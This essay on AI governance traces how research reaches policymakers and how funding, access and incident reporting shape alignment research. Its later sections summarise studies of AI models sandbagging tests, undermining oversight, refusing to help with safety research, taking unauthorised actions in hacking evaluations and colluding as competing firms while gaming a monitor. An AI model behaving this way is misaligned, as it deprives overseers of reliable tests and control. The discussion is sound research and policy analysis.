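Another way to cope with a weak test is to attach cheap duties to it. Keeping records, reporting incidents and letting outsiders inspect a model might cost a tenth as much as a delay. If these duties prevented even half of the harm, they would be worthwhile for any model with more than a 2.5% chance of being dangerous. In the example, 3 of the 75 models that pass the mediocre test (4%) are dangerous, so the duties should apply to those models too. This supports California's approach of requiring reports from every large developer, whatever its models score. Mistaken delays and bans cost more, so they need stronger evidence, which the reports can help supply.

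## How findings and people cross between the fields

A government can make little use of an AI incident report if none of its staff can interpret it. Officials need to know what researchers have found, and researchers need to know which questions officials have to decide. Experts can write joint reports for governments, governments can hire technical staff for their own institutes, and consortia can bring researchers and officials together. Individual researchers can also move into policy or ask a politician for a meeting.

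### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit because they wanted a shared account of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. Bengio has final responsibility for it, but a team of more than 30 people from both fields wrote it. Casper was one of the writers, and Ben Bucknall, who helped map the open problems in technical AI governance, led a chapter.

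Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The full draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, ran the secretariat.

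Governments can comment on the text but can't dictate it. The panel gives only technical feedback. The report recommends no policies, so countries that disagree about regulation can still accept its description of the facts. China nominated an expert, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not on the published list. Several American companies did review the draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

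The report is meant to help with the evidence dilemma. Waiting too long is dangerous, but governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work. A summary of existing research can't supply the missing evidence, but officials can use it to see which parts of a question researchers have answered. For example, Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that people use AI for fraud and to make fake intimate images, but they found little systematic data on how often this happens. An official could reasonably conclude that a law against such images need not wait, though with so little data it would be hard to find out afterwards whether the law had reduced their number.

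A yearly report also dates quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks become about five times as long between editions.

British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, so it reaches senior politicians. It is harder to tell whether the report has changed any decisions, because it contains no recommendations that could be traced in later laws.

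### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is about what researchers should study next. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, the second of its kind, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Some work for rival companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and others work for universities, civil society groups and government safety institutes.

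The main text groups research by stage in an AI system's life: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. The 2026 edition adds a fourth part on helping society withstand failures, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. A separate note groups the same research by policy area.

| Policy area | Aim | Some of the research it needs |
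|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Keep defence ahead of attack | Harder tests of hacking ability; faster repair of software flaws |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Keep weapons skills away from novices | Studies of how much a model helps an attacker; filters for training data |
| Child safety | Prevent AI-made abuse images | Shared data filters; detection tools; safeguards that survive retraining |
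| Mental health | Detect and prevent harm to users | Measures of sycophancy; real-world trials with gradual release |
| AI agents in the economy | Make agents reliable and secure | Confined environments; live monitoring; ways to identify an agent |
| Open-weight models | Limit misuse after an irreversible release | Tests of deliberate retraining for harm; lasting removal of dangerous knowledge |
| Loss of control | Keep AI development under human control | Tests that work on models that recognise tests; checks on AI that supervises AI |

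Researchers tend to specialise in a method, while officials usually have a problem to solve. A researcher who works on filtering training data may not think of it as child protection, and an official responsible for child protection may never have heard of it. The note lists filtering under biological weapons, child safety and open-weight models, so officials in three departments could see a reason to fund the same work.

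Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They write that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them and ways to hold developers accountable. Casper, who has long argued this, was one of three lead writers, but the steering committee also included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. A conclusion that blames developers' practices is more persuasive when people from the industry have helped write it. The summary doesn't count the incidents, so "many" could mean a third of them or nearly all.

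The conclusion also fits some policy areas much better than others. On child safety, the contributors consider the science comparatively mature and see standards and adoption as the main obstacle. On loss of control, they report that models already make safety testing difficult by recognising tests or undermining oversight. Companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI, and people may struggle to check that supervision. More accountability would help with child safety, but preventing loss of control still needs alignment research.

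Because risks cross borders, the contributors want rivals to share safety research. They expect sharing to do little or no competitive harm, except where it involves sensitive intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that this exception may be large.

The Consensus and the *International AI Safety Report* broadly agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because at least ten people worked on both, including Bengio, Casper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

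### The American institute

A government with its own researchers doesn't have to wait for the next international report. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) gives an insider's account of the institute's first year. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, joined in April 2024, on the same day as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Congress had not authorised or funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for a very small staff out of money left in its budget. Reich cost the government nothing, because American law lets universities and foundations pay for people to work as government employees.

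The institute worked on the science of safety testing, designed and ran tests, and spread good practice at home and abroad. Christiano was mainly responsible for the tests. The institute could inform lawmakers and regulators but couldn't make rules itself. Reich uses watermarking to show why lawmakers needed technical help. A legislature can order companies to put a hidden mark in everything their AI generates, but lawmakers don't have the expertise to design one, and nobody can enforce the law unless engineers agree on a technical standard.

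In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Reich thinks voluntary testing suits companies because they can say that outsiders test their models, which might protect them from liability after a disaster. Reich often worried that people would treat the tests as certifying that a model was safe, though the tests covered only a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

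In March 2025 Reich hoped the work would survive the change of president, since both administrations had reason to fear those dangers. The institute has survived in a weaker form, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

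Critics fear that the government will alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more money and attention. Outsiders can't judge who is right while the results stay secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that in September the White House had also not yet released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August. Officials can still use the results of secret tests, but alignment researchers can't learn from the tests or point out mistakes in them.

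### The British institute

The British AI Security Institute describes its work as rigorous research to enable the governance of advanced AI. In one study, it compared how well open-weight and closed models can carry out cyberattacks. Two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials can use this gap to estimate how long defenders have to repair their software after a company restricts a dangerous new skill in a closed model. Defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download an equally skilled model.

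Some of the institute's staff work close to ministers. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The hacking figures that Narayan gave Parliament came from the institute's tests. In October the institute joined three other public bodies in announcing measures against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

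The clearest sign of influence came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. On the same day, his office published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), an article in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, called the letter ominous and reported that it had alarmed Burnham, whose government had taken a more lenient approach to AI than the rest of Europe.

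The timing suggests that the letter mattered, though Burnham may already have been planning the announcement, and a speech is easier to produce than a law. But few outside researchers could have written to a prime minister on a Sunday and seen the letter published the next day.

The institute's weakness is its access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that neither company would let the institute test its newest model. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Three weeks earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science and technology committee, had written to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the break-in at Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked what duties companies have to report such incidents.

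Government testers can also cause incidents. Narayan listed the institute alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as organisations that had reported AI agents going beyond what their operators intended. Technical staff in government therefore need the same precautions they recommend to companies.

Institutes in different countries can share their methods. In November 2024, ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched an international network of institutes. Reich describes two possible bases for membership. There is a good case for excluding China from a network based on democracy and human rights, but one based on open science and dangers that every country wants to avoid should be open to any willing government. Members would probably agree more easily without China, but the network would have less influence on Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models.

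### Consortia and relationships

Most researchers will never work for a government institute, but some work with one from outside. The American institute had a consortium that, by NIST's count, included more than 290 companies and organisations, as well as state and local governments. Members worked with government scientists on evaluations, red-teaming, model safety and security, AI-generated content, and managing the risks of generative AI. Less formally, academics and civil society leaders from several countries spent a day in September 2024 advising the institute's leaders and staff, as described in the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

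In *Troubling translation*, Serena Oduro, Alice Marwick, Charley Johnson and Erie Meyer (2025) conclude that research reaches policy through relationships, and that clear communication is not enough. They question the common advice that researchers should "translate" their findings for policymakers, which usually means using simpler language. They focus mainly on sociotechnical research and examine two case studies: the American institute's consortium and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of researchers and government leaders. They conclude that researchers have to find their way among academics, officials and practitioners who don't meet on equal terms.

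An official who knows a researcher can call and ask which of two drafts would work. An official reading a written summary can't ask follow-up questions, and its writer may not know that the official has to make a decision next week. Oduro and colleagues also recommend existing routes into policymaking that many academics may not know about. Such routes can be obscure, like the law that let Stanford lend Reich to the government.

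Two case studies can't show how much relationships matter relative to clear writing. That would require comparing, for instance, officials who received only a summary with officials who also met its author. Three of the four work at Data & Society, the research institute that convenes the Collaborative, so they know the Collaborative well but also have a reason to think that bringing people together works.

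*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a study inside a start-up, offers some support. The company had about ten people in development and related roles, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer. Jarvers condensed the parts of the European Union's AI Act that concern developers into 14 requirements, on subjects such as documentation, data and human oversight. In a workshop, three groups of staff wrote down what they already did about each requirement, suggested ways to meet it, and then ranked the suggestions together.

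Some requirements matched what the staff already wanted to do to improve the product, and their existing work satisfied others. They saw the rest as paperwork. They favoured requirements that helped users or their own work, and tended to dismiss those meant for outside verification as box-ticking.

The workshop went better than the templates studied by Nahar and colleagues, which data scientists mostly ignored. Letting developers design the measures may explain the difference, but the start-up was also small, had chosen to prepare early, and sold no products that the Act classes as high-risk. Collaboration did not solve the whole problem. The staff liked the verification requirements least, but regulators depend on them, so developers' enthusiasm is a poor guide to which rules are worth having.

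### What American state committees heard

If findings spread through relationships, they should be missing where those relationships don't exist. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to look for such gaps. It found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI, and that 18 of these had published at least one report. The reports often come before legislation, so they show what lawmakers are hearing.

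The team noted every risk that a state report explicitly mentioned and matched it to the AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents into 24 categories. They then compared how many state reports and how many research documents mentioned each category.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
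| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 22% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

None of the 18 reports mentioned the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, which is the central concern of alignment research. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because if each report had a 48% chance of mentioning the risk, the probability that all 18 would omit it would be less than one in 100,000.

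The comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The research documents are in the repository because they classify AI risks, while a state committee might be mainly interested in jobs or in chatbots for public services. The committees' reports range from 5 to 100 pages, and short ones have less room for unlikely dangers. Most date from 2023 or 2024, and Vermont's is from 2020, so none of the committees knew about the incidents of 2026.

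The choice of speakers may also matter. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and 3 from civic groups. Across the reports, committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and they mentioned no risks for its use in farming. But industry's presence can't fully explain the lack of discussion of alignment, since the heads of some AI companies warn about losing control of AI. Which companies send people and what the committee asks them may matter more.

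European legislators have heard about alignment. A commenter on *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* pointed out that the AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" in connection with systemic risks. In the American states, interpretability could be a way to introduce the subject. Half of the state reports include the concern that people can't see how AI systems reach their decisions, so a committee might well invite an interpretability researcher, who could then explain why a system's goals matter too.

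### Fellowships and job moves

A researcher who wants to work on policy usually needs training and a first job. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that accept outsiders and pay them or cover their costs. The Centre for the Governance of AI runs summer fellowships in London and Washington. ERA, in Cambridge, offers ten weeks of research on either safety or governance, and the Longitude DC Intensive is for technical people moving into policy. A longer residency at MATS takes up to 30 people, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and has advisers from the British and American institutes and from AI companies.

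The selective full-time research programmes accept around 3–10% of applicants. Anthropic's accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000, or roughly 32 people. Governance has fewer places. Charbel-Raphaël, who complained about the lack of training, could name only three organisations with advanced courses, one of which took about ten people at a time. A fourth organisation, ML4Good, was turning its technical course into one on governance.

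The figures suggest that most people go into research or to companies. In the estimate for 2026, research fellows outnumber all other fellows by more than six to one, and older American figures on new AI PhDs are consistent with this. cleverhack notes that the main MATS programme frequently leads to jobs at AI companies, but gives no percentage.

Even a good record of where fellows end up is not enough to measure a fellowship's effect. Suppose that 60 of 100 policy fellows work in government two years later, and so do 45 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. The programme has then changed about 15 careers. Programmes that reject more than 90% of applicants have plenty of such applicants to follow up.

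Some people have crossed over. Christiano went from alignment research to the American institute. Lisa Soder, who co-wrote the position paper on the need for more technical talent in governance, now works at the European AI Office. Experienced people may matter more than the totals suggest, because one person who understands evaluations can improve an entire rule.

People also move from government to companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Such a person's contacts are useful to both governments and companies. Rules on declaring interests and giving up conflicting posts seem more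 practical than a ban on moving between the two, which would protect public bodies but discourage specialists from joining them.

### ControlAI's cold emails

Some advocates write to politicians directly instead of going through fellowships. The campaign group ControlAI emailed members of both Houses of the British Parliament, most of whom it did not know. It got 60 meetings, and 20 of the people it met signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction and that governments should take the risk seriously. The figures come from an interview with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, who told AI safety researchers about the result and found them very surprised. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* cites the figures as evidence that people who dismiss governance are badly calibrated.

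ControlAI's result shows that politicians will meet strangers to talk about extinction, and that some will sign a warning. Researchers who assumed that nobody in politics would listen were wrong. The result is also hard to reconcile with the view that influence depends on relationships, since ControlAI had no political network to draw on. Perhaps signing a warning requires less trust than taking advice on the wording of a law, where an official has to rely on a researcher's judgement.

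The success rate of one in three is less informative than it looks. It counts only politicians who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the email. If ControlAI had sent 600 emails, for example, only 1 in 30 would have led to a signature. Some of the 20 who signed might already have agreed with the statement, and signing commits a politician to very little. One participant in the LessWrong discussion worried that people agree with whoever is in the room and forget it once back among their allies.

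ControlAI could learn more about whether its emails work, with little extra effort, by choosing at random which politicians to email first. If those politicians then asked more questions in Parliament about AI than those not yet emailed, or voted differently on it, the emails would be the likely reason. MIRI, which has also turned to persuading governments, could test its approach the same way.

### Leaving the companies or staying

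Alignment researchers at frontier companies face a choice about whether to stay. On 8 October 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to the staff who care most about the dangers. His advice conflicts with a training system that sends many newcomers to those companies.

There is a good case for leaving. If Casper is right about safetywashing and the Jevons paradox, a respected safety team may do more for its company's reputation and speed than for safety. Somebody who leaves can usually speak more freely and take scarce skills to a government institute, a university or an independent evaluator. Another possible employer is LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to work on safe AI. He therefore has some interest in the outcome, though he may well have founded LawZero because he already held this view.

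The main argument for staying at an AI company is access. Employees can study unreleased models and see what goes wrong in daily use, while outside evaluators need an invitation. Employees can also argue for a method when the company decides what to test on its largest models. If the most careful people leave, less careful people may replace them. Warnings from current staff, such as the employees' letter of July 2026, may also be more persuasive because the signatories are speaking against their employers' interests.

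If one safety researcher resigns, the company can hire another and little changes inside it, but it can't quickly replace half its safety staff if they resign together. It might then slow down, or it might release its next model with half as many people checking it. A law that requires thorough testing before release makes slowing down more likely, because the company would need those people before it could launch. Without such a law, a mass resignation could leave the public less safe, at least for a while.

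The choice also depends on how much influence the researcher has in their current job. Someone who can delay a release, or who regularly persuades managers to adopt safeguards, would give up a lot by leaving. Someone who has warned managers for years without changing anything would probably achieve more at an institute that can't find enough people to test the same company's models.

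## How institutions shape alignment research

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind at the end of 2023 for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), thinking he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) calls that view "a bad take". Some work is easiest to do inside a company, such as full-scale training or studying the internals of the most capable models. But Irving thinks company researchers easily come to see this work as the part that matters, so their safety efforts cover a fairly narrow range of strategies. In 2026 he left the institute to found Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research, with colleagues from its alignment team and from the research group Timaeus.

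Governments and companies partly determine what independent researchers can study through their decisions about funding, access and disclosure. Some researchers also want to design institutions and AI systems together, which would make the institutions part of what has to be aligned.

### Public money

UK AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. That first sum was large for the field, since Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder, had given technical alignment research around $12 million in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, several charities, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

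UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants worked with the institute's staff to improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. Sixty projects won grants, or about one application in thirteen. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

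UK AISI's *Grants* page lists a Challenge Fund that pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project and an earlier scheme that supported 20 projects on risks to society as a whole. The British public research agency ARIA runs Safeguarded AI, which funds work on mathematical proofs about AI systems.

The Alignment Project may not last. UK AISI had promised to open a second funding round in summer 2026, but by August it wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely that year. It still expected to offer other academic grants. One round can pay for a project, but a university needs funding for much longer to hire a professor or train doctoral students in alignment.

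### Two early results

The Alignment Project helped fund a study of alignment midtraining, in which developers train a model on documents that describe the principles it should follow. This stage comes after training on a huge collection of text and before training on examples of good behaviour. Developers hope the model will apply the principles in situations those examples don't cover.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this with an invented task in which a model had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of seven rules, while others read about dispatchers who maximised profit. The team then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted.

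A model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the team repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, however, the two versions described the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often. An auditor who could only talk to them would probably have missed the difference in behaviour.

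Midtraining also did little for rules the later examples left out. When the examples covered five of the seven rules, one model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. Another model's rate rose only from 26% to 37%.

These experiments used models of up to 110 billion parameters, which few academic groups could afford to train without help. Even with funding, Baines and colleagues did not know how companies do their own midtraining, so they relied on public descriptions. They warn that their methods may not match current practice at frontier companies. Outside researchers cannot study whether midtraining works as companies use it until a company shares its methods or lets them test those methods.

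The second result is theoretical. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the economics of incentives to AI systems whose goals and abilities are unknown. In their simplest examples, the AI chooses a number a, and the best choice for the person is θ. The person's loss is (a − θ)², but the choice that best serves the AI's goal is a = θ + b, where b is the AI's bias. If θ is 10 and b is 2, the best choice for the AI's goal is 12, which gives the person a loss of 4.

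A developer may test an AI before deciding which actions to permit. A capable AI can fail the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak one can't fake a pass. If more capable AIs are also less biased, the developer can do as well as if it knew every AI's ability and bias. It gives more freedom to AIs that demonstrate more ability, so capable AIs have no reason to hide theirs. If more capable AIs are more biased, the developer would like to restrict those with high scores, so capable AIs pretend to be weak. Testing is then useless, and the developer's best option is to give every AI the same permissions.

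This matters for frontier safety policies because a model that knew about such a policy and wanted to avoid its precautions would have a reason to score badly. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately oversimplified and have not tested them on real models. The theory also assumes that an AI behaves as if it had stable preferences, which may fit future systems better than current ones.

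### Access and legal protection

The UK institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 depended on early access. Its researchers had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports no sabotage by any of the four models tested, including a preview version of Opus 4.5. But that version and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. The institute could not rule out that a model would sabotage research if it was confident it would not be caught.

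The institute can't repeat this test on a new model before its release without access to the model. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld their newest models from it. Resolution expects companies to keep their most capable models from the public for longer and to share them only with organisations that invest heavily in security. Companies may not be free to make that decision alone. Resolution plans to be large enough to afford the security. Its first fundraising target is $100–150 million, and it aims to have 40–80 staff within two years. The founders admit that they may take experienced researchers whom new organisations need, and that they have few openings for beginners.

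Companies' terms of service for public chatbots commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so researchers who try this for a study risk a suspended account or a lawsuit. For example, a study of whether a chatbot's safeguards on suicide wear down over long conversations might need thousands of conversations that look exactly like misuse.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers could decide who qualifies, so that criminals couldn't get protection just by calling themselves researchers. The main argument for putting these protections into law is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when a study embarrasses it.

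Open-weight models avoid much of this problem because researchers can run them on their own computers. Companies also fund such work; for example, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. But the best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so this research may miss problems that appear only in the most capable systems.

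### What incident reports make possible

An incident report can become data for alignment research. In July 2026, AI models took unauthorised actions during the UK institute's hacking evaluations. The institute disclosed the incident, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, who work there, then examined what it revealed about alignment failures in Claude Mythos 5 and other models (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). To study a company's incident in the same way, outsiders would need the company to share its records.

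California's requirement that companies report critical incidents should eventually help researchers see whether incidents involving loss of control are becoming more common, which they can't reliably do while companies choose what to disclose. The law keeps individual reports out of the public record, but the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Researchers won't be able to tell from a summary why a model misbehaved, because for that they need the model's instructions, actions and written reasoning. The state could let approved researchers read these confidentially, as hospitals do with patient records. Less than 1% of the papers in *Whose Safety?* used evidence from systems in public use, so even limited access would add a lot.

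### Who chooses the questions

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money for the Alignment Project, so it helps to pay for research on problems that its own products may have. UK AISI sets the scope, and its *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks revising their proposals with a sponsor from the institute, and UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears against reports on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but it favours projects with predictable steps over, for example, a mathematician's attempt at a proof that may never work.

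The published awards don't obviously favour companies. One went to LawZero, whose founder Bengio tells safety researchers to leave frontier developers, and the results of the midtraining study cast doubt on a prominent alignment method. But a funder influences research mainly through the proposals it rejects and the ones researchers never write. UK AISI could make this influence easier to judge by publishing the topics of all 800 applications, without the applicants' names.

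Narrowing may be a bigger problem inside companies. Resolution believes that most of their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Its founders have an interest in saying so because they are raising money for theoretical work. But their view is consistent with the review by Delaney and colleagues, which found that nearly two thirds of company papers dealt with human feedback or interpretability. Resolution chose to be independent partly because "we might need to yell" if the research finds only obstacles.

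Charitable money is not fully independent of the companies either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that much of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation, employees of frontier developers, and donors who have probably invested heavily in AI. Chen asked how likely the companies' value or revenue was to fall drastically, for example by 80%, within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Claude but would have guessed higher. In such a crash, safety research would lose funding just as its staff lost other job prospects, though AI development might also slow, leaving more time for the work.

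### Rules for groups of AI agents

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose aligning AI agents partly through institutions built for them. They argue that training can't guarantee good behaviour. A model may learn goals that its developers did not intend, or ignore its instructions when they get in the way. Well-behaved agents may also do harm as a group, as Großmann warns. Pierucci and colleagues would therefore add rules outside the model, with penalties that make obedience the agent's best choice whatever its goals are.

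In a governance graph, the points are the legal statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the arrows are the permitted moves between them. A public file called the manifest lists the rules and penalties. A program called the Oracle monitors agents and opens a case when it detects signs of a violation. Another program, the Controller, applies the penalty and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite. Agents can return to active status by behaving well.

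The penalties are the important addition. Telling an agent not to fix prices gives it a norm, whereas a rule in this scheme also has an "or else". The penalty deters an agent that wants profit if

p × S ≥ G,

where p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from the violation. If fixing prices earns an extra $100 and the chance of a penalty is 40%, the penalty has to be at least $250.

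Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Language models ran two competing firms that sold the same two products. Each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. Earlier research had found that models in this game tend to divide the market, each firm taking over one product, even though nobody tells them to and they can't talk to each other.

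The team used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. The pairs played under three conditions, with 90 runs per condition. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's instructions included a written ban. In the third, the governance graph was in force, with fines that began at 35% of a round's profit and could rise to all of it.

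| Result | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and the pair of GPT-5 Minis colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairs, but it required frequent enforcement. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

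The scoring makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The Oracle looked for four patterns, and two of them, market concentration and specialisation by each firm, also determined the collusion score. Firms could have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in another way, such as both making less of everything. The 16% fall in profits suggests competition did increase, but some of that fall came from the fines. Average prices would be a better test.

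Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that their market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. Outside a simulation, an agent might also act where no Oracle monitors it, or return under a new name after a suspension. Deterrence fails if an agent expects to control the system that punishes it, because no later fine would matter. The approach is therefore much better suited to small, visible, repeated harms than to a takeover.

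### Full-stack alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions, including companies, markets and governments, with what people value. Its main example is social media. A person wants meaningful contact with friends, but the recommendation software measures engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The software may be perfectly aligned with the company's goals even if it keeps the person scrolling all night.

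Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how people represent values. A record of someone's choices doesn't distinguish friendship from compulsive scrolling. Written principles, such as the constitutions some developers give their AI systems, can be too vague to settle new cases. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to a person and separate lasting values from habits and social pressure. A health assistant with such a model might work out that its user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

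Edelman and colleagues admit that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, but it has given policy researchers a vocabulary. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) draws on it to compare national approaches to AI, including those of the European Union, China and South Africa. A practical difficulty is that somebody must decide which desires count as values. Edelman and colleagues do not want to impose one idea of a good life, but people often disagree about whether a habit is an addiction or a pleasure.

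A broader definition of alignment may also leave the technical problem unsolved. Even if a country agreed on exactly which values its AI systems should follow, developers would still have to get a model to act on them, and the models in the midtraining study could endorse a charter while choosing profit. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that AI should actively help people flourish. The team, which includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writes that this should complement safety work, not replace it. Funders will have to budget for the two separately, or money meant for preventing loss of control could go to projects that promote well-being, such as better wellness apps.

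### Making companies' alignment decisions visible

Every alignment method involves choices that are not purely technical. A company that trains a model on human feedback decides whom to hire as raters, what guidelines to give them, and what to do when they disagree. It also decides which principles the model should follow and which harms to deal with first. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) offers a method for examining such decisions.

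The method uses a theory from organisation studies, in which markets, states, professions, corporations and communities each have their own standard of what is reasonable. An analyst first works out which of these standards guided a company's decisions. For example, hiring the cheapest raters through a contractor suggests a market standard, while letting a community vote on the principles suggests a different one. The analyst then looks at how the standards fit together, which existing institutions the AI system might disrupt, how organisations respond, and what harms could follow. Sarkar and Faik illustrate this with an AI tutor.

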